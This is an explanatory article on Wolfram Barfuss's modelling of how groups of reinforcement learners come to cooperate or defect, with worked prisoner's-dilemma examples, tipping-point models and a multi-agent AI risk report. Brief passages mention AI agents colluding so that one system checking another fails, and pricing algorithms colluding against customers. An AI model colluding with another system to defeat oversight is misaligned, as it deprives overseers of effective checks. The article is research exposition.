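# Wolfram Barfuss on learning dynamics and multi-agent AI safety

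## Barfuss's position and how it differs from aligning a single AI system

Wolfram Barfuss is a theoretical physicist and sustainability scientist at the University of Bonn. He uses mathematical models to study when groups whose members all learn from experience end up cooperating. The members can be households, states or computer programs. Most AI safety research is about whether one AI system will do what the people it serves want. Barfuss's work leads to the question of what happens when many such systems learn at the same time, each changing the conditions under which the others learn. If the group's behaviour depends on that mutual adjustment, testing its members one by one will not reveal it, and safety research has to study the group as well.

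Barfuss received his doctorate in 2019 from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and the Humboldt University in Berlin. He then worked in Leipzig, in Leeds and at the Tübingen AI Center before moving in 2023 to Bonn's Center for Development Research (ZEF), where he holds the Argelander chair for modelling transitions to sustainability, according to his ZEF profile, *Wolfram Barfuss*. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation involving AI, gave him €172,000 for 2023 to 2025 to find out when agents learn to cooperate without their designer intending it.

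### Learning, dilemmas and alignment

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. An agent observes the state of its surroundings, acts, observes the new state and receives a reward, a number indicating how good the step was. Over many rounds, it starts to favor the actions that brought more reward. In one common version, the agent compares the reward it got with the reward it expected and adjusts its strategy based on the difference. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents do this at once, so the best strategy for each keeps changing as the others learn.

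Barfuss uses reinforcement learning as a model of people as much as of machines. In slides for a talk at CWI, the Dutch research institute for mathematics and computer science, Barfuss (2025) called it a "general prototype model" for intelligent and adaptive decisions. The University of Bonn's announcement of his appointment, *Investigating Collective Action* (2023), lists states, cities, companies and households, but not AI systems, as examples of the "intelligent actors" he has in mind.

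Barfuss is interested in how such actors behave in a social dilemma, where each gains by acting selfishly but all would be better off if all cooperated. In *Collective Cooperative Intelligence*, the slides of a seminar talk, Barfuss (2022) used the standard example, the prisoner's dilemma. If both agents cooperate, each gets 1. If both defect (act selfishly), each gets 0. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator loses 2. An agent gets more by defecting whatever the other does (3 against 1 if the other cooperates, 0 against −2 if not), so two self-interested agents both defect and get 0 each instead of 1.

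*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines alignment as getting an AI system to act on the values and preferences of its principal, the person or organisation it acts for. Alignment in this sense is a property of a single agent. If two aligned agents play the prisoner's dilemma, each for a principal who cares only about their own payoff, both defect. Neither agent has malfunctioned, but both principals are worse off than if the agents had cooperated. Barfuss used the prisoner's dilemma to explain social dilemmas and drew no lesson about alignment from it, but it is the simplest case of a group failing even though every agent in it is aligned.

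### From collective cooperation to human-machine ecologies

In *New Directions in Cooperative AI*, presented to an audience of AI researchers that May, Barfuss (2022) described a gap between two bodies of work. Complex systems theory, the study of how large-scale patterns arise from many interacting parts, explains cooperation among individuals that the theorist keeps deliberately simple. Machine learning and cognitive science study capable individuals in changing surroundings but pay little attention to the group. Hardly anyone, he wrote, had modelled how cooperation arises among individuals who each learn for themselves. He proposed a research agenda to join the two. The abstract mentions no danger in leaving them apart, only lost opportunity: advanced AI systems could not use principles of cooperation that nobody had yet discovered, and applications in which people and machines learn together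 might fall short of their potential.

In his seminar slides, Barfuss criticized the existing tools in more detail. Classical game theory assumes hyperrational players, has trouble choosing between several possible equilibria, and lacks a theory of how players reach them. (An equilibrium here is a set of strategies that further learning doesn't change.) Deep multi-agent reinforcement learning can handle complicated environments, but it uses a lot of computing power and researchers struggle to explain its results. Barfuss then divided his own agenda into questions about the individual (which traits of agents promote cooperation), the environment (which of its features promote cooperation) and the collective (when cooperation appears in large groups).

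The design of the individual agent still matters. Barfuss considered it obvious that agents who care about others' rewards cooperate more. He thought the effects of curiosity, caution or a preference for control were much less clear, because they depend on which other agents have the trait and on the agents' shared environment.

In 2025, Barfuss, Flack and colleagues published the agenda as a perspective article in the journal PNAS, titled *Collective cooperative intelligence*. It defines its subject as the ability of a collective of intelligent decision-makers to act together to improve their common welfare. The article has fourteen authors, several of them from AI research, but Barfuss alone designed and carried out the research. It mainly compares complex systems science with multi-agent reinforcement learning.

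| | Complex systems science | Multi-agent reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Understand cooperation first, then improve it | Improve cooperation first, then understand it |
| Environment | Few dimensions | Many dimensions |
| Cooperation | An action the agent can simply choose | A behaviour the agent has to learn |
| Marks of success | Level of cooperation; a plausible and simple mechanism | Total welfare; an algorithm that scales and generalises |
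| Tools | Dynamics and mathematical analysis | Algorithm design and simulation |
| Strengths | Explanations by analysis; little computing | Agents of different kinds; large environments |

In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating is one of two available actions, but an agent in a simulated fishery has to discover which long sequence of movements and catches amounts to restraint. Barfuss and colleagues want to keep some of this complexity in models small enough to analyse, so they replace the noisy learning algorithms with equations for how the agents' strategies change together on average. They call this approach collective reinforcement learning dynamics.

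They object that multi-agent simulations need a lot of computation, are random and are hard to interpret. The safety reading of the table goes slightly further than they do. It implies that a developer who trains a group of agents until their joint score is high, and only then asks why, has little reason to expect the score to hold up when conditions change. The article itself gives other reasons for urgency. It lists fisheries, the atmosphere, biodiversity, infrastructure, education and healthcare as things that cooperation has to maintain. It treats AI mainly as a source of methods, though it also says in one sentence that the rapid advance of AI makes it imperative to bring the two perspectives together.

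Barfuss gives machines a larger role in the abstract of his talk for the online series Modeling Talks. He writes that people and machines increasingly adapt alongside one another in what he calls "human-machine ecologies". In his view, whether such a mixed population does well or collapses depends on whether many self-interested learners can reach a result that is good for the group. He adds that researchers can seldom tell in advance. He expects that studying the average course of learning, instead of thousands of separate runs, will produce results that hold for whole families of learning algorithms and show things that no single run would, such as why a group gets stuck in a bad outcome.

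This is the closest he comes to stating a thesis about AI in his own words. He supports it with an environmental example, how natural tipping dynamics affect sustainable collective action. A paper on the same subject, which Princeton University lists under 2026, has "Human Cooperation" in its title. His question now includes machines, but the worked answers are about people and their environment. Applying those answers to AI agents assumes that reinforcement learning describes both people and AI agents well enough.

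### From bad equilibria to bad dynamics

Barfuss's most direct contribution on AI risk is part of a 44-author report that the Cooperative AI Foundation published in February 2025. In it, Lewis Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of groups of AI agents into miscoordination (agents with the same goal get in each other's way), conflict (agents with different goals miss a result that would have been better for all) and collusion (agents cooperate where they should compete). They also describe seven risk factors behind such failures. The appendix on author roles names Barfuss as the leader of the section on one of these, "destabilising dynamics". Hammond, the lead author, contributed to every section, and David Parkes and Georgios Piliouras advised on this one, so the text is not purely Barfuss's. The title page states that authorship does not mean endorsement of every claim in the report.

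In the section, Hammond and colleagues argue that studying equilibria, the states in which a group of agents could settle, leaves out too much when agents adapt to one another. Such agents may never settle, or may cause harm before they do. Game theorists usually identify the equilibria and ask whether they are desirable. Hammond and colleagues instead treat the group as a non-linear dynamical system, meaning a set of quantities that change over time according to equations in which a small cause can have a large effect. If the agents do not adapt, only their actions and the state of the environment vary, but if they do, their strategies change too. The learning algorithm then drives the system, and settings such as the learning rate, which governs how far each new experience shifts an agent's strategy, help determine how it develops.

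This framing reveals additional risks. A group can have a good equilibrium but never reach it because its behavior is cyclic or chaotic, or it can leave a good equilibrium abruptly after a small change from outside. Even a single agent that doesn't learn can get stuck in a loop, the authors note, but several adaptive agents have many more ways to become unstable.

Their main real-world case is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes and almost eight times as many trades went through as at the same time the day before. Later studies concluded that high-frequency trading algorithms contributed to the crash by exploiting temporary market imbalances, but did not cause it. The crash is a good example of interactions causing harm too quickly for people to stop. It is weaker as an example of learning gone wrong, because agents can create a feedback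 loop by reacting to each other without learning.

The authors relied on theory and small simulations for the more exotic dynamics. They knew of no chaotic behaviour in the frontier AI systems of early 2025, and the Cooperative AI Foundation conceded in its own summary, *New Report*, that most of the dynamics behind the seven risk factors had not yet emerged.

### Why alignment is not enough

The explicit argument about alignment is in another part of the report, on the implications for AI safety. Akbir Khan, an AI researcher then at University College London, led that part. Barfuss is connected with it only as a co-author of the report.

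The argument is that alignment is not enough even with one agent, since somebody may misuse an aligned system, and an aligned system may be incompetent. The problem is worse with several agents, because even capable, aligned agents with "arbitrarily similar objectives" may produce "arbitrarily disastrous outcomes". On this view, similar goals alone do not limit how much damage is possible, though the claim does not cover how likely disaster is.

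When the principals' interests differ, their agents can inherit the conflict and reach an outcome that is worse for both, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Agents can also fail to coordinate when they share a goal, as Hammond and colleagues showed in an experiment with GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model. They trained one copy further on US driving rules, which require drivers to pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, which in the experiment required them to pull over to the left. The two copies then had the shared goal of making way for an ambulance on a simulated two-lane road. They blocked it in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the extra training.

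The authors call this a simple experiment. They expect miscoordination to become easier to deal with as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another, but they do not expect the same of conflict. When agents have conflicting goals, greater capability may make the outcome worse, because each agent becomes better at pursuing its own goals. Conflict is therefore harder to solve by improving each agent separately.

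The report uses a "thin" notion of alignment, faithfulness to a principal, and acknowledges a "thick" one, on which an aligned system does what is good. Suppose each agent in the prisoner's dilemma counts both payoffs equally. If the other agent cooperates, cooperating brings a combined payoff of 2 and defecting brings 1. If the other defects, the combined payoffs are 1 and 0. Cooperation is now the better choice in both cases, so the dilemma disappears, which fits Barfuss's remark that concern for others obviously helps. Thickly aligned agents could still block an ambulance. But the claim that "alignment is not enough" depends largely on the assumption that each agent will work for whoever deploys it, which seems a fair guess about products that people pay for. The report also discusses an intermediate arrangement, in which a single agent acts for several principals at once, and calls it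 a partial solution that still needs philosophical and technical advances.

### The case for putting the single system first

Researchers who put single-agent alignment first can reasonably reply that stable dynamics do not make a group of misaligned agents safe. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is stable, and an economy of AI systems that routinely harms people might be too. More cooperation does not guarantee safety either. Several schemes for controlling advanced AI have one system check another's work, and they fail if the two collude. Making AI agents more cooperative could therefore do harm if they have the wrong goals. Barfuss's 2022 abstract does not discuss this possibility, but the 2025 report does, and it counts collusion as a failure for that reason.

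Barfuss appears to have published no sustained argument for or against single-agent alignment. The closest is his remark on a 2022 slide that machine learning focuses on "a single intelligent individual", which is about research methods. Any answer to the reply has to come from the report he co-signed.

Hammond and colleagues concede that the safety of even one advanced AI system is "far from solved" and that settings with many agents are strictly more complex. They give this as one reason why researchers have neglected such settings. They leave out risks that would arise in essentially the same way with a single system, and they put alignment in that category, without wishing to diminish its importance. They offer their work as a complement to research on single systems, and nothing in it would make a badly aligned agent trustworthy.

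They do not concede that research on groups of agents can wait. By their account, the vast majority of safety research has dealt with one AI system, often with one human in mind, while companies were already deploying agents in the same markets. They seem right on that point. Solving alignment first and studying groups afterwards would be sensible if companies had waited for alignment before deploying agents together, but they did not. Some group-level measures also do not depend on the agents' goals. A trading halt, for example, stops aligned and misaligned algorithms alike.

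## How learning agents are modelled together, and why they can be unstable

Any measure aimed at a group of learning agents depends on predicting how the agents will change one another. Barfuss makes such predictions with equations for the average course of learning. *Deterministic limit of temporal difference reinforcement learning for stochastic games* (Barfuss, Donges and Kurths, 2019) derives the equations, and *Learning dynamics* (Barfuss, 2024), a chapter of his course notes, goes through the derivation line by line.

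### From trial and error to an equation

The model consists of agents and an environment that can be in one of several states, such as a healthy or a depleted fishery. In each state, every agent chooses an action. Together, these actions determine the probability of each next state and the reward each agent gets. An agent's strategy is the set of probabilities with which it chooses each action in each state.

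Each agent also keeps an estimate of how good each action is in each state. The gap between that estimate and what happens is the reward-prediction error:

error = (1 − γ) × reward + γ × estimated value of the next state − current estimate

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent values future reward relative to present reward. If γ is 0, the agent values only present reward. The agent then corrects its estimate by adding α × error, where α is the learning rate.

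The agent still has to turn its estimates into choices. In the 2019 equations, it picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × estimate), so it favours actions that look good but still tries the others. The higher β is, the more strictly it keeps to the action that looks best. Adding α × error to an estimate therefore multiplies that action's weight by exp(αβ × error). This turns a rule about estimates into a rule about probabilities:

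new probability = old probability × exp(η × error) ÷ Z

The effective learning rate η is α × β. Z is the sum of "old probability × exp(η × error)" over all actions, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Up to this point the error comes from a single experience, which depends on chance. Barfuss replaces it with the average error the agent would see if everybody's strategy stayed the same. To get the average reward for an action, he goes through every combination of actions the other agents might take and every state that might follow, weights each reward by its probability and adds them up. He averages the value of the next state in the same way. The current estimate becomes (1/β) × the logarithm of the action's probability. Because the error subtracts this term, rare actions get a boost, which pulls the agent back towards choosing all its actions equally often. Barfuss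 and colleagues call this forgetting. One type of learner, the actor-critic, judges its actions against a separate estimate of how good each state is, and its equation has no forgetting term.

In the resulting system, each set of strategies leads to exactly one next set. In effect, each agent has a perfect model of its current environment, including the other agents' current behaviour but not how those agents learn. Barfuss offers other interpretations that lead to the same equations, such as an agent collecting an infinite batch of experiences before each change of strategy.

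No real agent learns from infinite batches of experience, so the equations are only useful if they closely approximate learning from large finite ones. Barfuss and Mann (2022), in *Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty using deterministic reinforcement learning*, checked this on a simple task with one agent, using batches of 128 and 1,024 experiences. The equations described learning well when batches were large, and computing them was about 100 times faster than running the algorithm. They also give the same answer every time. Because they assign a direction of change to every possible strategy, a researcher can use them to map where all starting points lead, whereas a simulation only shows the paths that were run.

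### A worked example

This example uses the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as before: 1 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, 3 for a lone defector and −2 for the cooperator. There is one state, and the agents give no weight to future rewards and learn without the forgetting term. The effective learning rate is 0.1, and both agents start with a 50% chance of cooperating.

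Against such a partner, cooperating brings −0.5 on average and defecting brings 1.5. The weight for cooperation becomes 0.5 × exp(−0.05), or 0.476, and the weight for defection becomes 0.5 × exp(0.15), or 0.581. The new chance of cooperating is 0.476 divided by the sum of the two weights, or 45%. Repeating the calculation gives 40%, and so on.

| Updates | Chance of cooperating | Average reward for cooperating | Average reward for defecting | Average reward per agent |
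|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −0.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 45% | −0.65 | 1.35 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 40% | −0.80 | 1.20 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 12% | −1.64 | 0.36 | 0.12 |

Moving towards defection raises an agent's reward if its partner doesn't change. With these payoffs, an agent's average reward is 3 times its partner's chance of cooperating minus 2 times its own. Lowering its own chance from 0.50 to 0.45 would therefore raise its reward from 0.50 to 0.60. But the partner makes the same change, which lowers the agent's reward by 0.15, to 0.45. Because both agents keep making this change, their rewards fall at every step.

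This decline is at least predictable. The agents head for mutual defection and stay there. In other games, learners may never settle at all.

### Why guarantees for one learner fail for several

Q-learning is a common algorithm that values the next state by the best action available there. Mathematicians have proved that it finds the best strategy for an agent learning alone, provided that the agent keeps trying all its actions, its learning rate shrinks over time, and the rules of its environment stay the same.

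Other learners break the last condition, because they are part of each agent's environment. By the time an agent has learned a good response to the others' strategies, those strategies may have changed. Researchers call this the moving-target problem. A group of learners may still settle, but the proof for a single learner no longer guarantees it.

If a group of agents doesn't settle, their strategies may cycle, repeating the same sequence of values. Or the strategies may become chaotic, in which case they stay within bounds but never repeat, and two groups with almost identical starting points soon behave quite differently. Long-range prediction then fails even though the equations contain no randomness. The usual test for chaos is whether the largest Lyapunov exponent, which measures how fast neighbouring paths move apart, is positive.

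Barfuss and colleagues found that learning agents can settle, cycle or behave chaotically in a single game modelled on penalty kicks in football. The keeper scores by choosing the same side as the kicker, and the kicker scores if they choose differently. One agent's choices also determine when the two swap roles. If both pick sides at random, each gets 0.5 per round on average.

With a discount factor of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.02, two Q-learners reached this solution after about 600 steps. At a learning rate of 0.8, they kept overshooting it and circled it indefinitely. Actor-critic learners moved chaotically at the lower rate. The forgetting term explains much of the difference between the two types of learner, because it pulls Q-learners towards random choice, which happens to be the right answer in this game.

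At the higher rate, the actor-critic learners got stuck in an outcome where one agent won every round. The other agent could not respond, even though its prediction errors pointed to a better action. The equation multiplies old probabilities, so an action whose probability has reached 0 stays at 0.

Instability isn't necessarily harmful, though. The Q-learners that kept cycling earned about 0.5 per round on average, the same as those that settled. How harmful a cycle is depends on what happens during it to the agents, or to anyone who relies on them.

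Learning can become chaotic even with few agents and a simple game. In *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi (2025) cite studies of two-player games by Galla and Farmer and of many-player games by Sanders and colleagues, which both found that learning could settle, cycle or become chaotic. Rudd-Jones and colleagues write that convergence for several learners has been proved only under restrictive assumptions, such as that one agent's gain is always another's loss. The actor-critic learners did not settle in the penalty game, which is purely competitive, so even that assumption does not guarantee convergence for every learner and environment.

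### Cooperation that lasts two million steps

The equations also have to fit the algorithm they describe. Barfuss has helped to correct his own earlier work on this point. Ordinary Q-learning updates after every step, and it updates only the estimate for the action the agent has just taken. The 2019 equations update the estimates for all actions at once. Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025), in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, point out that this describes agents that learn from large batches, although the 2019 paper's title might suggest otherwise. A widely used model from 2003 has the same problem, and some later researchers have used the model without mentioning it.

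To see how much this matters, they ran ordinary Q-learning with two agents in a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent received 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received 5 and the cooperator 0. The agents had a learning rate of 0.01, a discount factor of 0.8 and no memory of earlier rounds. The older equations predict that such agents settle within a few hundred steps, each cooperating about 23% of the time.

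The simulated agents did not do this. In a run that started with cooperation probabilities of 50% and 48%, they spent about 70,000 steps in a lopsided phase and then began to oscillate permanently. In another run, starting from 90% and 70%, they seemed to have learned to cooperate. After about two million steps, cooperation broke down, and they passed through the same lopsided phase into the same oscillation. These are single runs, and the timing varies between runs, but anyone watching the second run for a million steps would probably have reported stable cooperation. Goll and colleagues call such a phase metastable, meaning that it lasts a long time without being an equilibrium.

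This happens because agents rarely update their estimates for actions they rarely take. Suppose agent B almost always defects. It keeps its estimate for defection current but updates its estimate for cooperation so slowly that its behaviour hardly changes for a long time. Agent A adapts to this near-constant defector by cooperating about 27% of the time. Eventually B's estimate for cooperation catches up, and B begins to cooperate more. That raises A's rewards, and since A mostly defects, the increase mostly raises its estimate for defection. A then almost stops cooperating. B's rewards from defecting fall, B cooperates still more, and the process repeats with the roles swapped.

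Their new equation multiplies each action's update by the probability that the agent takes that action. For two agents with two actions each, it requires tracking four estimates instead of two probabilities, but it reproduces both the long phases and the oscillations. It has the same equilibrium as the older equations, at about 23% cooperation, but the stability of that equilibrium differs. At the exploration setting they used, the equilibrium attracts the learners when the discount factor is below about 0.75. Above that value, any pair whose strategies differ even slightly ends up circling it.

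The oscillations in this game therefore depend on a high discount factor, and the authors concede that it is debatable whether a game with one state should have a discount factor at all. With a discount factor of 0, their agents settled where the older equations predict. The authors expect other mechanisms to produce similar effects without discounting, for example in public goods games with several agents, but they worked out only the prisoner's dilemma.

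Their advice seems sound either way. They recommend tracking all the variables that change during learning, because an agent's estimates can drift while its behaviour looks settled. Learning in batches reduces the moving-target problem, but they think it leaves the cause in place, because the other agents keep changing.

### When noise and ignorance help

Two of Barfuss's other papers give reasons to doubt that a designer should make learning as smooth and well informed as possible.

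Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, let two agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each remembers the previous round. With memory, cooperation can be a true equilibrium. Three pairs of strategies are possible resting points:

- **All-Defect:** both agents always defect.
- **Grim Trigger:** an agent cooperates only if both cooperated in the last round.
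- **Win-Stay, Lose-Shift:** an agent cooperates if both made the same choice in the last round, and defects otherwise.

Only Win-Stay, Lose-Shift supports cooperation robustly, because it recovers from mistakes. If one agent defects by mistake, both defect in the next round and then both return to cooperating. Under Grim Trigger, the same mistake leaves them defecting until both happen to try cooperating in the same round.

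The authors first removed all randomness from the learning. Agents then reached Win-Stay, Lose-Shift from at most 40–50% of 250 random starting points, and only if they learned slowly and explored little. Next, the authors let the agents learn from finite batches of 2,048 or 4,096 experiences, so that each update contained some error. Over 1,000 runs, the share that ended in Win-Stay, Lose-Shift rose above 80%. The authors suspect that random errors dislodge agents from the two worse equilibria more easily than from the cooperative one, but have no formal theory of this yet.

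Noise therefore helps these agents cooperate, and better information would remove that benefit, whereas a lone learner can only gain from more information. The result may not hold for every algorithm, since these agents explored by occasionally picking an action at random, not by the exponential rule of the 2019 equations. The authors also have pricing algorithms in mind, where more cooperation would be unwelcome because the same fluctuations could help sellers collude against their customers.

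Ignorance of the environment can have a similar effect. Barfuss and Mann studied two agents who face either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, each half of the time. In a stag hunt, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable, and mutual cooperation gives higher rewards. Agents who could tell the games apart always defected in the prisoner's dilemma. Barfuss and Mann then made both agents' observations less reliable. A little uncertainty lowered the agents' rewards, because they sometimes defected in a stag hunt by mistake. Beyond a critical level of uncertainty, cooperating in both games became stable. An agent that cannot tell the games apart has to respond the same way in both, and the stag hunt can make cooperation the better choice overall. Some starting points still led to mutual defection.

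The benefit disappeared when only one agent was uncertain. That agent learned to cooperate in both games, and its better-informed partner exploited it whenever they were in a prisoner's dilemma. Barfuss and Mann infer that an outside authority may have to maintain shared uncertainty, because individuals have a reason to escape it.

They also revisited the penalty game and found that learning stabilised when neither agent could tell who was keeper and who was kicker. But uncertainty can also destabilise learning. In another task, a lone agent had to keep moving between two places and got no useful information about where it was. If it explored little, it fell into a cycle with the worst possible reward. They decline to draw a general rule, which seems right because the effect varies so much between environments.

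Barfuss and Mann used equations without noise in the learning itself, which worked well for their question. But Barfuss and Meylahn showed that such equations can underestimate how often agents will cooperate. The 2019 paper contains another case where the equations may be misleading. In a dilemma with two states, the agents do best by taking turns at exploiting each other, which gives each an average of 5 per round, compared with 3 or 4 for steady cooperation. Learners that both started at exactly 50% never came close to this solution, but learners that started at 51% and 49% found it if they valued the future enough. This is probably because identical agents with identical starting points stay identical without noise, and taking turns requires them to differ. Real learners would hardly ever be matched so exactly.

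Rudd-Jones and colleagues propose to keep the noise, arguing that averaging hides effects that depend on the path an agent has taken. They also object that making algorithms behave deterministically, as in the 2019 paper, reduces performance and doesn't scale to large problems. They instead follow each agent's internal parameters, such as its neural network weights, and include random terms for exploration, changes in the environment and learning updates. They then look for equilibria, cycles and chaos in recorded training runs.

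The objection about scale carries less weight because Barfuss mainly uses his equations to model algorithms, not as algorithms for use. The point about hidden randomness is harder to dismiss, because his own work with Meylahn supports it. But a method based on recorded runs can only describe those runs, so it gives up the map of all starting points that makes the equations attractive. Rudd-Jones and colleagues describe their approach as complementary to methods based on averages. In their PNAS article, Barfuss and colleagues list the role of noise in learning to cooperate as an open question and suggest studying it with equations that include random terms.

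## Tipping points and how much agents care about the future

A group's starting strategies, learning rates, learning noise and discount factor all affect the behavior it learns. A small change in the discount factor can move a whole group from defection to cooperation or back. Barfuss and colleagues show this in their 2025 PNAS article with two agents who share an environment that can collapse.

### A shared environment that can collapse

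The environment is either prosperous or degraded. While it is prosperous, the agents play the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as in the first worked example, and the chance of a collapse in each step is 0.1 times the number of defectors. Once the environment is degraded, each agent gets −5 per step whatever it does. The chance of recovery is 0.01 per step, so a collapse lasts 100 steps on average.

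Two agents who always defect keep this environment degraded about 95% of the time and get a reward of about −4.8 per step, compared with 1 for two cooperators. Whether learning agents avoid this depends on the discount factor. Barfuss and colleagues ran the averaged equations for actor-critic learners from 250 random starting points at each of 31 discount factors. All runs ended in full defection below a discount factor of about 0.7 and in full cooperation above about 0.85. Between those values, the outcome depended on the starting point.

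The lower threshold follows from the payoffs in Barfuss (2024), in *Supplementary Information for Collective Cooperative Intelligence*. Suppose both agents cooperate and one considers defecting once. It would get the lone defector's 3 with probability 0.9. With probability 0.1 the environment would collapse, and the agent would get −5 in that same step. The average is 2.2, which is 1.2 more than it gets by cooperating. Against this gain stands the risk of starting the next step in a degraded environment. Cooperation holds if

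immediate gain from defecting < discount factor × added collapse risk × value lost in collapse

Starting a step in the degraded state costs an agent 6, because it gets −5 instead of 1. The environment is still degraded one step later with probability 0.99, and the agent discounts that loss by γ. Adding up all later steps gives a total of 6 ÷ (1 − 0.99γ), so the condition becomes

1.2 < γ × 0.1 × 6 ÷ (1 − 0.99γ)

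The expected future loss exceeds the gain from defecting when the discount factor γ is above 0.67, which agrees with the value of about 0.7 in the runs. At γ = 0.5, the loss is 0.59, about half the gain. At γ = 0.9, it is 4.95, about four times the gain.

The loss grows so steeply because the collapse lasts so long, and foresight helps only when the losses are lasting. If the environment had a 0.6 chance of recovering at each step, even agents with a discount factor of 0.99 would expect to lose only 0.98 by defecting, and cooperation would fail.

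### When the starting point decides

At a discount factor of 0.75, each agent does best by doing what the other does, so cooperation and defection both sustain themselves. If its partner cooperates, an agent that defects gains 1.2 now but loses 1.75 in expected future value. If its partner defects, the agent gains 1.3 now by defecting too, and the added risk of collapse lowers its expected future value by only 0.74. The loss is smaller because the partner will probably cause a collapse anyway.

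An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting strategies from which learning leads to it. To find the edge between the two basins, Barfuss started one agent with a 95% chance of cooperating in the prosperous state and varied the other agent's chance. Both agents ended up defecting when the second agent started at 15%, and cooperating when it started at 17.5%. The edge lies between 16.47584% and 16.47587%, so a difference too small to notice in the agents' behaviour decided the outcome.

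Barfuss and colleagues suggest using the size of the cooperative basin as a measure of collective intelligence. If all starting strategies are equally likely, this size is the probability that the group will end up cooperating. As the discount factor rises from 0.7 to 0.85, the basin grows until it includes every starting point they tried. Average cooperation across runs therefore rises smoothly, even though each group ends up cooperating either fully or not at all.

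Runs that start near the edge can also look finished before they are. In the two runs closest to it, learning seemed to stop after about 180 steps, with each agent cooperating about 61% of the time. After more than 200 further steps with no visible change, one pair moved to full defection and the other to full cooperation. A developer who stopped training at step 300 would have seen two practically identical pairs.

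The agents' strategies had come close to an unstable equilibrium, which attracts learners from some directions and repels them in others. Near such a point, the average prediction errors barely change the agents' strategies, so learning slows down, which physicists call critical slowing down. Learning from the edge of the basin took about ten times as long as learning from near full cooperation, and about four times as long as from near full defection. Learning also slowed at a discount factor of about 0.75, where it took roughly twice as long as at low values and ten times as long as at high ones. Barfuss and colleagues think that such slowing could serve as an early warning.

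### Why lost cooperation is hard to regain

In those runs, the discount factor stayed constant. Barfuss also varied it slowly while the agents kept learning, raising it from 0.6 to 0.9 and then lowering it again in steps of 0.005. The agents defected until the discount factor reached about 0.83, then switched abruptly to almost full cooperation. On the way down, they kept cooperating until about 0.71, then switched back to defecting just as abruptly.

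This dependence on history is called hysteresis. At 0.75, a group that has never cooperated continues to defect, while a group that cooperated at 0.85 continues to cooperate. If a fall below 0.71 breaks cooperation, returning to 0.75 does not restore it, and the group has to reach 0.83. The gap can also help cooperation, because a temporary rise in concern for the future can have a lasting effect. Barfuss (2025) saw "potential for sustainability interventions" in this in the slides for his CWI talk, *Collective Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Sustainability Economics*.

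For this experiment, Barfuss used SARSA, a relative of Q-learning that has the forgetting term. Actor-critic learners lack this term and practically cannot return to an action they have almost stopped taking. Barfuss set the amount of exploration by trial and error, so the values 0.83 and 0.71 are specific to this setup. The gap between them is less surprising, since both outcomes sustain themselves over a range of discount factors.

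### Cooperation without reciprocity

Agents in this model see the state of the environment but not what their partner did last, so they cannot punish a defector or reward a cooperator, as agents playing Win-Stay, Lose-Shift can. Each cooperates only because its own defection might trigger the collapse. This reason to cooperate matters for problems such as climate change, where no outside authority can enforce cooperation and reciprocity is hard to keep stable among many anonymous actors.

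The result goes back to Barfuss, Donges and colleagues (2020), in *Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy*, also published in PNAS. In the "comedy", cooperation prevails among agents who started in a tragedy of the commons, where people acting in their own interest overuse a shared resource. In the abstract of *On Caring for the Future under Risk of Collapse*, a talk about this work, Barfuss limited the finding to a "sufficiently severe and time-distant" collapse. The distance matters because a severe collapse that was likely to come at once would deter even agents who valued only the present.

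Larger groups make restraint harder to sustain. In the two-state model, each defector adds a collapse risk of 0.2 divided by the number of agents. With 100 agents, that is 0.002, so a collapse has to be far more harmful to deter defection. In the 2020 paper, the critical impact for large groups converges to a fixed value per actor. That value does not depend on how much the group gains from each contribution, which researchers usually regard as the source of the dilemma.

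Tipping points do not always help, however. In *Ecologically-mediated collective action in commons with tipping elements*, Barfuss, Donges and Bethge (2024) found that a commons with tipping elements can create several kinds of incentives, some for conservation and some against it, even if the actors never interact directly. They also predict social tipping points beyond which cooperation sustains itself, but the unfavourable cases mean that a threat of collapse does not always make agents careful. The preprint appears to be an earlier version of *Natural tipping dynamics as catalysts of human cooperation* (Barfuss, Donges and colleagues, 2026), published in *Ecological Economics*.

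A separate group of researchers has since put the role of foresight on a broader footing. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, proved that a set of strategies is stable under two common types of reinforcement learning if each prescribed action brings its agent strictly more discounted reward than any alternative. They then worked out what this requires in several settings. In the simplest, cooperating costs an agent c and gives its partner b:

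| What supports cooperation | Condition on the discount factor γ |
|---|---|
| Grim Trigger in a repeated game | γ > c/b |
| Win-Stay, Lose-Shift in a repeated game | γ > c/(b − c) |
| Reputation, which agents see with probability q | γ × q > c/b |
| Changing environment, cooperating only while it is productive | γ > c/b_A |
| Changing environment, always cooperating | γ > c/(b_A − b_B) |

In the last two rows, cooperation gives the partner b_A in a productive environment and b_B in a degraded one. Any defection degrades the environment for the next step, and mutual cooperation restores it. The condition for always cooperating has the same form as the one above. A defector saves c now and loses b_A − b_B in the next step, with certainty instead of with probability 0.1. With the values Geng and colleagues simulated (b_A = 5, b_B = 2, c = 1), the discount factor has to exceed one third. Cooperating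 only in the productive state requires a discount factor above just 0.2, but the agents stop cooperating after a single exploratory defection, and the environment stays degraded.

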